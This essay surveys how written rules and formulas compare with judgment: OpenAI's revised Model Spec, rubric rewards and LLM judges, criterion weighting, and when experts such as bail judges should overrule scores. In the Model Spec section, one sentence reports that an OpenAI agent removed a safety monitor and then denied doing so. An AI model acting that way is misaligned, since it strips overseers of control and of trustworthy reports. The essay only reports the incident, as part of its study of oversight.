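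In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI also dropped most of the detailed style guidance, which had covered things like when to use bullet points.

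This move from rules to judgment was smaller than it may appear. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users essentially the same. Mowshowitz still regards the document as a set of rules for action, unlike Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character. However, users can now override the requirement to control side effects. For the most part, OpenAI gave its models more discretion over tone and formatting, where mistakes do little harm, and kept fixed rules for higher-stakes decisions.

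OpenAI also limited the judgment it asked for. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, but one that privately decides what people "really" want takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it should not treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision.

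Published rules let outsiders object before anything goes wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to go further. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, they commit to describing the principles a model should follow, how it should prioritize them, and which topics it should refuse.

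Weights can be public too. In 1970 Dawes proposed a point system that used explicit measures of merit and need to divide cuts in graduate fellowships among the University of Oregon's departments. His colleagues on the committee told him that nobody could systematize human judgment. Six months later they adopted such a system because they had realized that they could not defend cutting fellowships by intuition.

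Values can be harder to debate than weights because almost everyone agrees with them. Mowshowitz notes that few people would object to any of OpenAI's five values, but that the values often conflict. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases. If the document doesn't settle how much honesty should give way to care, the model has to decide each time, and its implicit weights may change from case to case. Inconsistent weighting made predictions much worse in Yu and Kuncel's hiring data. A written veto avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be weighed against anything.

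Written rules also give people something to check behavior against. OpenAI has published a set of test prompts for measuring how well its models follow the Model Spec, and Chan argues that developers should report the results of such checks and explain how they get their models to comply. These checks matter because models don't always follow written rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

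## Do weighted checklists beat overall verdicts when AI outputs are graded?

Rubric rewards use written rules to train a model, and they repeat the old comparison between experts and formulas with a language model as the judge. The judge can give an answer one score out of 10, or it can mark each criterion and let a program add up the marks. The criteria are the cues, and the outcome they are used to predict is usually which of two answers people prefer.

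### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria for a good response. It labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The small model then wrote 16 responses to each question, and a judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each response met each criterion. The reward was the weight of the criteria that a response met, as a share of the total weight:

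r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has four criteria: the response tells the person to call an ambulance (essential), asks about other symptoms (important), uses plain language (optional) and doesn't suggest waiting until morning (pitfall). A response that meets all of these except asking about other symptoms scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. Training then makes responses more likely if they scored above the average for their question.

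If a rubric has only one criterion, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, the formula gives the familiar reward of 1 or 0. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer. Rubrics can also help when a program can check the answer, by penalizing bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

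OpenAI had used a similar method a year earlier. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some human raters preferred responses about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. The team split a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental," and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. They added a weighted sum of about 20 such features to the score from an ordinary reward model. The sum is a proper linear model because they fitted the weights so that the total would rank synthetic responses in the order the policy required.

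Mu and colleagues chose this design because language models were more accurate when they answered specific questions than when they rated a whole response against a long policy. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety comparisons. But training on helpfulness data alone scored 95.8, so the human comparisons had made the model worse, and much of the gap may come from flaws in those comparisons.

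HealthBench, a public test from 2025 with 5,000 health conversations, popularized rubrics with explicit points. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Harmful advice can therefore cancel out several good features, and a conversation can have a negative score, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes.

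### Adding up the marks or judging the whole

Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on overall ratings from 1 to 10. When the judge saw only the question and the response, the trained model scored 23.9% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, compared with 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer. Rubrics raised the score to 34.8% when physicians wrote them and 35.9% when a language model wrote them from reference answers.

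The criteria clearly helped in those two rubric runs, but the judge read them all and gave one overall rating instead of adding up marks. Across the main experiments, this method did better than the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call potentially brittle. Their result goes against Dawes, because the judge combined the same criteria better than the formula did. One possible reason is that the formula could use only yes-or-no marks and four hand-picked weights, while the judge could give partial credit and consider things the rubric left out.

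*EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that average scores across separate abilities matched human judgments more often than overall scores did on writing tasks for online shops. The test has 3,861 queries from 69 tasks, such as describing products and answering customers. The team listed 37 abilities and chose the relevant ones for each task. Three language models scored each response from 0 to 10 on each ability, and the team averaged the three models' scores. People who work in retail also compared pairs of responses. The models' overall scores agreed with these people on 78.5% of the pairs, while an equally weighted average of the ability scores agreed on 82.5%.

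In this comparison, the checklist had better cues as well as a fixed rule for combining them. The prompt for the overall score named a few general qualities, such as correctness and language quality, whereas the team had used human feedback to develop the abilities for these particular tasks.

Liang and colleagues also counted every tie as a wrong answer. An average of three whole-number scores changes in steps of a third of a point, so two good responses may easily get the same overall score, while averages over many abilities rarely tie. If the overall scores tied on 8% of the pairs and the ability averages never did, giving half credit for ties would close the four-point gap. The test includes only the pairs on which all the annotators agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the cases where people weigh the same qualities differently.

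### Averaging a judge's scores

Overall scores are generally prone to ties, but averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, avoids most of them and takes little extra computation. A language model calculates a probability for every score it could give and normally reports only the most likely one. Suppose it gives one answer a 10% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 40% of an 8, and gives another answer 40%, 50% and 10% for the same scores. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.3 and 6.7.

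Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of an LLM judge's distribution over scores was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored answers one at a time without writing out their reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

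Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and in those pairs the means favored the right answer 69% of the time. Since a tie earns half credit, this accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The same calculation gives 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4.0 points. A finer scale did not reduce GPT-4o's ties, which occurred on 17% of the pairs when it scored out of 9 and on 20% when it scored out of 99. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with a Llama model that could give any score between 0 and 1 but nearly always chose 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers used its probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" instead.

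In 30 of 40 comparisons that used the probability-weighted mean score, judges were more accurate when they didn't write out their reasoning first. After writing out its reasoning, a model usually puts almost all the probability on one score, so the mean adds little information beyond that score. Smaller judges did benefit from reasoning when they had to name the better of two answers directly.

A fair test would therefore compare a checklist with the mean of a judge's overall scores, which Liang and colleagues did not include in their main comparison.

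### Good rubrics, poor rubrics and small judges

Whether a checklist beats an overall verdict can depend on how its criteria were chosen. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, compared direct verdicts with rubrics that a language model had written in one attempt. Each method did better on three of six benchmarks. The direct verdict was right more often on ordinary chat (87.2% against 82.4%), while the rubric was right more often on a harder set of chats (64.5% against 58.1%). The team then built rubrics more carefully, breaking broad criteria into narrower ones and testing them on sample responses. These rubrics beat the direct verdict on all six benchmarks, by 1 to 10 points.

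With a very small judge, the overall verdict may be almost worthless. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) nearly repeats Dawes's table with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. The model scored Amazon software reviews for qualities such as expertise and specific detail, and a program supplied the word count. The criterion variable was the number of readers who voted the review helpful. In a second task, the model scored news summaries, and the criterion variable was how much of the reference content each summary kept. The table gives rank correlations.

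| | Amazon reviews | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | −.11 | .02 |
| Random weights | .10 | .12 |
| Regression | .38 | .16 |
| Neural network | .41 | .18 |
| Weights based on how well each cue separates good texts from bad | .43 | .18 |

Even random weights beat the overall verdict, although they could be negative, unlike Dawes's. But the team did not test equal weights, and the result on Amazon reviews depends partly on length. The regression put 79% of its weight on word count and slightly negative weights on expertise and detail. The best formula still put 47% on length. A program can count words perfectly, so this result shows the value of adding an easily measured cue as much as that of splitting up the judgment.

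### Equal, official and learned weights

Liang and colleagues learned the weights for adding up marks from the human comparisons. They first fitted one set of global weights for all 69 tasks, then let each category's weights differ from the global ones and each task's weights differ from its category's, with a penalty for large differences. No weight could be negative. On new queries from the same tasks, agreement with people rose from 82.5% with equal weights to 85.2% with global weights, 87.1% with category weights and 89.0% with task-specific weights.

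Content had the largest weight in product descriptions and customer service, style in user reviews, and format in food delivery recommendations, which have to fit a fixed display. When the researchers left out a whole task and applied weights learned from the others, these global weights reached 84.6%, compared with 82.6% for equal weights. Knowing what generally matters therefore added about two points on an unfamiliar task, and comparisons from the task itself added several more.

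Learning does not always help, though. The team also tried four published methods that build their own features and learn how to combine them. Only one, at 86.3%, beat equal weights on the team's abilities. The others reached 82.4%, 75.6% and 74.1%.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, derived weights without human comparisons. A language model compared the criteria two at a time and picked the one more important for the question, and the researchers calculated the weights that best fitted its choices. Suppose a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" rewards the correct city, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a wrong answer that has the other two features beats a bare "Paris" by two marks to one. If the model picks correctness over each of the others, and the researchers set "more important" to mean three times the weight, the weights become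 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and "Paris" wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

These weights did better than equal weights on all six benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average. The largest gain was 4.2 points, from 72.0% to 76.2%, which they report as a relative improvement of 5.79%. Asking the model directly for each criterion's weight changed accuracy by less than a point on every benchmark and lowered it on two. The model was apparently better at comparing two criteria than at weighing the whole list at once.

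Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested equal weights, the official weights supplied with the PointRubric dataset, and weights learned by a small neural network from labeled examples. They combined two judges with five ways of turning a judge's answers into marks, and in each of the ten settings they counted how often the totals put a whole group of responses in the right order. Official weights did better than equal weights in four settings, worse in four and the same in two. Learned weights did better than equal weights in nine settings and slightly worse in one. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 521 groups, which would mean that switching from equal to official weights changed the number of correctly ordered groups by at most nine in any setting.

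This test favors equal weights because the true order depends only on how many criteria each response meets. If the judge never made a mistake, equal weights would always give the right order. Learned weights could improve on them only by correcting for the judge's errors, for instance by giving less weight to a criterion that the judge often marks wrongly. The result is therefore not evidence that people care about all criteria equally.

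Qian and colleagues found that the method of combining marks hardly mattered. Using the same criteria and marks, they tried grouping the criteria in a tree, reducing the weight of criteria that overlapped, and doing both. None of these changes improved accuracy by more than 0.3 points. But their starting point already weighted each criterion by its importance on a scale from 1 to 5, so they never tested equal weights. Their result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' if rough weights give most of the benefit.

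| Study | What the total should predict | Weights compared | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, familiar tasks | Unanimous human preferences | Task-specific against equal | +6.4 |
| Liang and colleagues, new tasks | Unanimous human preferences | Global against equal | +2.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Preferences on six benchmarks | Importance against equal | +1.3 to +4.2 |
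| Fan and colleagues | Number of criteria met | Official against equal | −1.0 to +1.7 |
| Fan and colleagues | Number of criteria met | Learned against equal | −0.2 to +5.2 |
| Qian and colleagues | Human preferences | Further adjustment against 1–5 importance | −1.7 to +0.3 |

Small differences in accuracy can matter more when the totals serve as rewards. Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on both kinds of total and measured how often its answers beat those in a standard set, correcting for length. The rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% with importance weights. For a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, the rates were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%.

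### Equal weights with unequal influence

Fan and colleagues also showed that criteria with equal weights can affect the total very differently. Many graders use a continuous mark, such as how much more probable the judge rates "yes" than "no." A criterion's "reward gain," as the researchers call it, is the average mark for responses that meet the criterion minus the average for those that don't. Its real influence is its weight multiplied by this gain. For one judge, Mistral-7B, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so a criterion one standard deviation above the average counted about two and a half times as much as an equally weighted one that was one standard deviation below.

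This resembles the mistake of adding raw test scores to raw grades. Putting the criteria on a common scale, the obvious remedy, lowered accuracy on PointRubric from 75.3% to 70.3%. Fan and colleagues did this by using the true labels to rescale each criterion so that responses that failed it had an average mark of 0 and responses that met it had an average mark of 1.

For example, suppose meeting criterion A raises its mark by 20, meeting criterion B raises its mark by only 4, and both marks have a typical random error of 4. Rescaling divides A's error by 20 and B's by 4, leaving errors of 0.2 and 1. B's error is now as large as the difference between meeting the criterion and missing it. In the raw total, B's small gain kept its influence small relative to A's, so the judge's confidence served as a crude weight for reliability, which the rescaling removed.

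But the raw marks let one very confident judgment outweigh several others, so Fan and colleagues limited them to the range between the typical low and high marks in each group of responses. This raised accuracy to 77.2%. When they used the totals to train a model to write, its score on a writing test rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the raw marks and to 52.2 with the limited ones.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, weighted each criterion by how reliably the judge answered it. They put each criterion to the judge in six different wordings and gave it less weight when the answer changed with the wording. Across five benchmarks and three judges, this method was 1.5 to 13.4 points more accurate than equal weights, though part of the gain came from taking a majority vote of the six answers. Randomly changing the weights from one case to the next halved validity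 in Yu and Kuncel's hiring data, but here the weights change from response to response according to how far the judge can be trusted on each criterion.

### Why the studies disagree about weights

The flat maximum predicts that different sets of reasonable weights will rank a varied set of answers in much the same way. The choice of weights matters more when a judge compares two answers to the same question, because criteria that both answers meet or both miss cancel out. Suppose two answers each meet eight out of ten criteria, including one that the other misses. With equal weights and yes-or-no marks they tie, but any difference between the weights of those two criteria breaks the tie. If equal weights tied on 12% of the pairs and importance weights ranked 70% of those pairs correctly, accuracy would rise by 2.4 points, close to the average gain that Yang and colleagues found.

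Fan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Official weights did better than equal ones for both judges with yes-or-no marks, which often produce ties, but in only two of eight settings with other kinds of marks. Liang and colleagues' scores are much finer, so their gain probably comes less from breaking ties and more from real differences between the tasks. A longer rubric should also produce fewer ties and make the exact weights less important, unless one criterion matters far more than the rest.

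Overlap between criteria can help or hurt. If good answers tend to meet all the criteria, the weights hardly matter. But if three criteria reward the same recommendation and only one rewards explaining the drawbacks, equal weights count the recommendation three times. Yang and colleagues found that reducing the weight of correlated criteria, without considering their importance, raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points over equal weights. Language models may be especially likely to write overlapping criteria when they write many in one attempt.

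The judge's quality mattered more than the weights in most of these tests. With equal weights, replacing Mistral-7B with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised accuracy in Fan and colleagues' test from 75.3% to 84.9%. In a harder test with six responses and 16 criteria per question, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 37.0%. Mu and colleagues' smallest grader judged 44% of the yes-or-no statements correctly, and their largest judged 94% correctly.

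In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied grades from a college chemistry course where teaching assistants had marked 1,240 written answers against checklists. For three of the four exam questions, a weighted sum of the marks reproduced the grades almost exactly, with weights close to whole numbers. Combining the marks was already mechanical, so only the marking remained hard to automate. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the assistants on 78.0% of the individual marks, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. In a separate test of research reports, two AI judges disagreed on about 14% of the criteria that asked for a list of items but 28% of those about critical analysis. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend asking about each criterion separately, because when a judge marks several together, a good impression on one may raise the marks on the others.

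The choice of criteria can matter even more. Pan and colleagues compared human-checked criteria with criteria that a language model wrote for the same questions. On one benchmark, with equal weights and the same judge, accuracy was 79.1% with the human-checked criteria and 53.8%, barely better than guessing, with the model-written ones. Weighting the model-written criteria by the judge's certainty raised accuracy only to 55.1%. On a second benchmark the drop was much smaller, from 60.9% to 58.3%, but the judge was wrong on about two pairs in five even with the human-checked criteria.

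## Rare cases: when should an expert overrule the score?

Paul Meehl, who argued for using formulas, also gave the best-known argument for sometimes ignoring one. In his 1954 book, he imagined an equation that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the 750 imagined cases used to build it. If 1 person in 1,000 has a broken leg on a given night, a sample of 750 people has about a 47% chance of including none, and one or two would be too few to estimate a weight from.

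Nearly everyone on both sides accepts the example, but they disagree about how often experts can tell a real exception from an imagined one. A broken leg is an easy case because an X-ray can confirm it and it nearly rules out a trip to the movies. A manager who senses that a job candidate lacks drive may also feel that the formula has missed something, but that impression is hard to check, and how much it should change the prediction is unclear.

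Yu and Kuncel accept that an assessor who correctly spots red flags can beat a formula, but they doubt that this happens much in hiring. They rely on lens-model research, which measures how an expert's departures from a weighted sum correlate with the outcome's. This correlation, called C, is usually small, but it is better evidence about ordinary cases than about rare ones. Suppose 1 case in 100 contains a fact that lowers the outcome by three standard deviations of its usual unexplained variation. An expert marks down exactly those cases, by three standard deviations of the expert's own unexplained variation, and adds only noise to the rest. C is then about .08, the same as for the typical clinician in Goldberg's data, even though the expert caught every rare case.

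### How many overrides have to be right

Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions in 1,000 cases, 10 of which are broken-leg cases. It gets 750 right but gets all 10 broken-leg cases wrong. An expert reviews the predictions and corrects 9 of those 10, but also sees exceptions in 40 ordinary cases and overrules the formula. The formula was right in 30 of those 40, so the expert turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones.

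| | Formula alone | With overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Broken-leg cases right | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ordinary cases right | 750 of 990 | 730 of 990 |
| All cases right | 750 | 739 |
| Total cost of errors | 440 | 280 |

In the last row, an ordinary error counts as 1 and a missed broken leg as 20. The expert's overrides lowered the number of correct answers but cut the weighted error total by more than a third. They do more good than harm whenever a missed broken leg is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an ordinary error, because the nine broken legs caught then outweigh the net loss of 20 ordinary cases.

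For a general rule, let B be the cost of the error that a correct override prevents and A the cost of the error that a mistaken one introduces. If a share p of the overrides are correct, each override saves pB and loses (1 − p)A on average, so overriding pays when

p > A / (A + B).

If a missed exception and a false alarm are equally bad, more than half of the overrides have to be right for overruling the score to help. If a missed exception is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, slightly more than 1 in 21 is enough. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed exception, more than four in five have to be right. In the example, 19 of the 49 overrides (39%) were right. A correct override did 10 times as much good, on average, as a wrong one did harm, so the expert needed to be right only about once in 11 times.

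The expert's overrides help less when broken legs are rarer. If only one of the 1,000 cases were a broken leg, the same expert would catch it 90% of the time, preventing an average loss of 18. But the expert would still overrule the score in about 40 ordinary cases, for a net loss of about 20, so the overrides would do slightly more harm than good. For them to do more good than harm, the expert would have to raise fewer false alarms, or missing a broken leg would have to be even more harmful.

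High stakes alone don't justify letting an expert overrule the score, because a formula can account for them too. A court that becomes more worried about crime can keep the same risk score and lower the threshold for detention. An override adds something only when it changes how people are ranked, by identifying someone whose score is too high or too low.

### Bail judges

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The law requires the judge to base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In New York, the prediction is only about whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train and test an algorithm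 that predicts failure to appear.

The study shows how judges treated people the algorithm would have flagged, although the judges were not overriding its predictions because they had not seen them. They released 48.5% of the 1% of people the algorithm rated riskiest. If the judges had been good at spotting exceptions, the people they released from this group should have appeared in court much more often than the algorithm predicted. It predicted that 62.6% of the group would fail to appear, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, so the judges had at most some insight into who the exceptions were.

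Stricter judges did not concentrate on the riskiest defendants either. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed more people than the most lenient group. It could have drawn all of these extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from there. In a simulation, jailing the same number of people as the judges did, but in order of predicted risk, reduced failures to appear by 24.7%. The simulation assumed that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar records, though Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results under much more pessimistic assumptions.

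They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, which produced a model of the judge like Goldberg's, but nonlinear. Releasing people in the order given by its predictions worked much better than the judges' actual decisions. On average, the judges made worse decisions when they departed from their usual practice, which is where their insight would have appeared if they often noticed broken legs.

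*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received two risk scores and a recommendation for each defendant. The scores came from a simple system that added up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. Across 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

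Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate (missed court dates or new arrests) among the defendants each judge released with the rate if the judge had released the same number in order of score. Because the number released was the same, a judge could not beat the algorithm just by being stricter. Nobody could observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges released nearly everyone with certain scores. Those judges' cases therefore gave a good estimate of how similar defendants detained by other judges would have behaved.

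The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random (standard error 14 points). If everyone had been released, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people the judges released.

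The judges' overrides might be defensible if they accepted many small errors to prevent a few terrible crimes. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only new violent offenses. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. However, they used the lowest cost in each category, so a murder counted as much as an assault. This weighted test would therefore give little credit to a judge who was good only at preventing murders.

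The judges also had little chance to discover anything unusual. They generally decided before the hearing, based on the report. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant questions. The study is strong evidence against overrides based on a quick reading of a file, but weaker evidence against overrides by a doctor who has examined the patient.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan has a more cautious estimate for New York City. He found that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be much higher.

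### What the better judges did differently

Luck alone does not explain the better judges' performance. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half correlated .64 with performance in the other, after correction for noise. The better judges overrode the score no less often than the rest and had no more experience. The only background characteristic that clearly mattered was past work as a police officer, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

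Both groups used the facts in the score in much the same way, so the difference between them probably came from how they used other information. At a given score, the weaker judges were less willing to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people when a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. In a survey about deciding whether to require bail money, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

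The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After a weaker judge handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges hardly changed. A shocking case is easy to remember, so it can make an ordinary defendant look like an exception.

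These comparisons are only suggestive, because Angelova and colleagues could not measure individual judges precisely. Their better group includes every judge with more than a 10% estimated chance of beating the algorithm, so some judges in it probably do not beat the algorithm. A court that wanted to let only the best judges override the score would have the same difficulty identifying them.

Public pressure did not improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterward, while misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

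### Sales forecasts and store shelves

Bail judges never learn what the people they detained would have done, so they cannot find out whether many of their overrides were right. Sales planners can check theirs by comparing both the computer's forecast and their own adjusted one with actual sales. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. People's adjustments typically made forecasts more accurate and less biased for only slightly more than half of the products.

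Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. One plausible explanation is that a planner who raises a forecast may simply be hoping for a good month, while one who cuts it sharply has heard something definite, such as news that a big customer has canceled. Like the broken leg, that news would be a relevant fact missing from the model.

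*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each product in the experiment, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The retailer could therefore see what happened under both decisions, which avoids the main problem in the bail studies.

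The merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products in the growth stage but lowered it for products whose sales had leveled off or were falling. Past sales are a poor guide when a product's sales have only started to grow, so the merchants probably knew something about those products that was not in the tool's data. For older products, the tool already had a long sales record to work from.

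The retailer can apply this result by allowing overrides only for growing products, without knowing which merchants have good judgment. A planning department could similarly ask for a written reason before anyone raises a forecast. The bail study doesn't suggest such a simple rule, because the good and bad judges overrode similar numbers of recommendations for people with similar recorded facts.

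Frequent overriding is not in itself a sign of expertise. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. But they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew better when the guidelines did not fit.

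### How averages hide rare failures

Anyone who compares formulas by average accuracy can easily miss a broken-leg problem. Suppose a second formula also gets 750 of the 1,000 cases right, but catches all 10 broken legs and makes 250 ordinary errors. If missing a broken leg is as bad as making 20 ordinary errors, the first formula, which misses all 10, does as much harm as 440 ordinary errors, yet both formulas are 75% accurate. Catching all 10 broken legs would raise the first formula's accuracy by only one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for an accuracy of 75% measured on 1,000 cases.

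Weighted sums are especially prone to this failure because strength on one cue can make up for weakness on another. Suppose a formula gives the professor points for loving movies, living near the theater and having a free evening. Those facts stop mattering once the professor breaks a leg, but the formula still adds the points.

Rubrics for AI outputs can fail in the same way. The physicians who wrote the criteria for HealthBench could subtract at most 10 points for any one fault. Suppose an answer about a medicine meets 16 one-point criteria for qualities such as clarity and completeness, but loses 10 points for recommending a dangerous dose. It would score 6 and beat a shorter, safe answer that meets only five of the criteria. A written veto would prevent this if its author had thought of the danger.

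### Rare inputs and reward models

A reward model does not have to add up merits in this way, because its inner layers can learn that a dangerous dose makes an answer's other good points irrelevant. But if the training data contain few such cases, training does little to teach the model this. Suppose a dangerous dose determines which answer is better in 5 of 100,000 training pairs, and the model scores the worse answer two points higher in all five. At a penalty of 2.13 each, these errors add about 11 to the total penalty that training is designed to reduce. If the average penalty per pair is 0.5, that total is about 50,000, so the five errors account for about 0.02% of it.

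The reward model may still rank such answers correctly, since the language model it was built from was probably trained on a good deal of text about overdoses. The reward model's average accuracy is almost no help in judging whether it does, because getting all five pairs right instead of wrong would change that average by 0.005 percentage points.

Averages can hide failures even on everyday questions. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference scores from an existing dataset. The overall correlation was .47, which many developers would find acceptable. But using GPT-5's scores to choose among the four answers gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

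Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores, because some prompts drew good answers from every model and others drew poor ones. GPT-5's scores reflected those differences, which raised the overall correlation but did not help it choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only .27, and GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs. It did much better when it compared two answers directly. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% for separate scores, although 500 deliberately easy pairs raised both figures.

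Landesberg recommends testing a judge on the decision it will have to make, instead of relying on overall agreement. For the same reason, rare dangers need their own test. To be 95% confident that a reward model gets fewer than 1 in 10 dangerous-dose pairs wrong, a developer would need to test it on 29 representative pairs without an error. If such pairs make up 5 in 100,000, finding 29 by random sampling would take about 580,000 pairs. Writing them on purpose takes far less work, but the test then covers only the dangers its writers have thought of.

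## Missing cues and distribution shift

A broken leg makes a formula wrong about one professor on one night, but a formula can also be wrong about many cases at once if it leaves out something important that used to be correlated with the cues it includes. The omission does little harm while that correlation holds, and developers may never notice it. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build a formula and the cases it later scores, can break the correlation.

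Suppose the value of an answer, V, is the sum of its clarity, A, and its accuracy, B. Both vary equally, but the formula measures only clarity. If r is the correlation between A and B, the validity of A is

√((1 + r) / 2).

When people write clearly mainly about subjects they know, the correlation r between clarity and accuracy in their answers might be .6, and a formula that uses only clarity would have a validity of .89. Its validity falls to .71 on answers where clarity and accuracy are unrelated, and to .45 where the clearest answers tend to be the least accurate and r is −.6. Cross-validation on the original answers would not reveal these drops, because clarity and accuracy are linked throughout that set.

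The shift also makes the predictions too extreme. Each extra point of clarity goes with 1 + r extra points of value, which is 1.6 points in the original answers but only 1 point when r is 0. The sign can even change. If accuracy varies twice as much as clarity and r is −.6, each extra point of clarity goes with a loss of 0.2 points of value. Dawes trusted people to know the direction of a cue, and they would be right that the clearer of two equally accurate answers is better, but a formula that doesn't measure accuracy can't hold it constant.

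### A reward that leaves out lava

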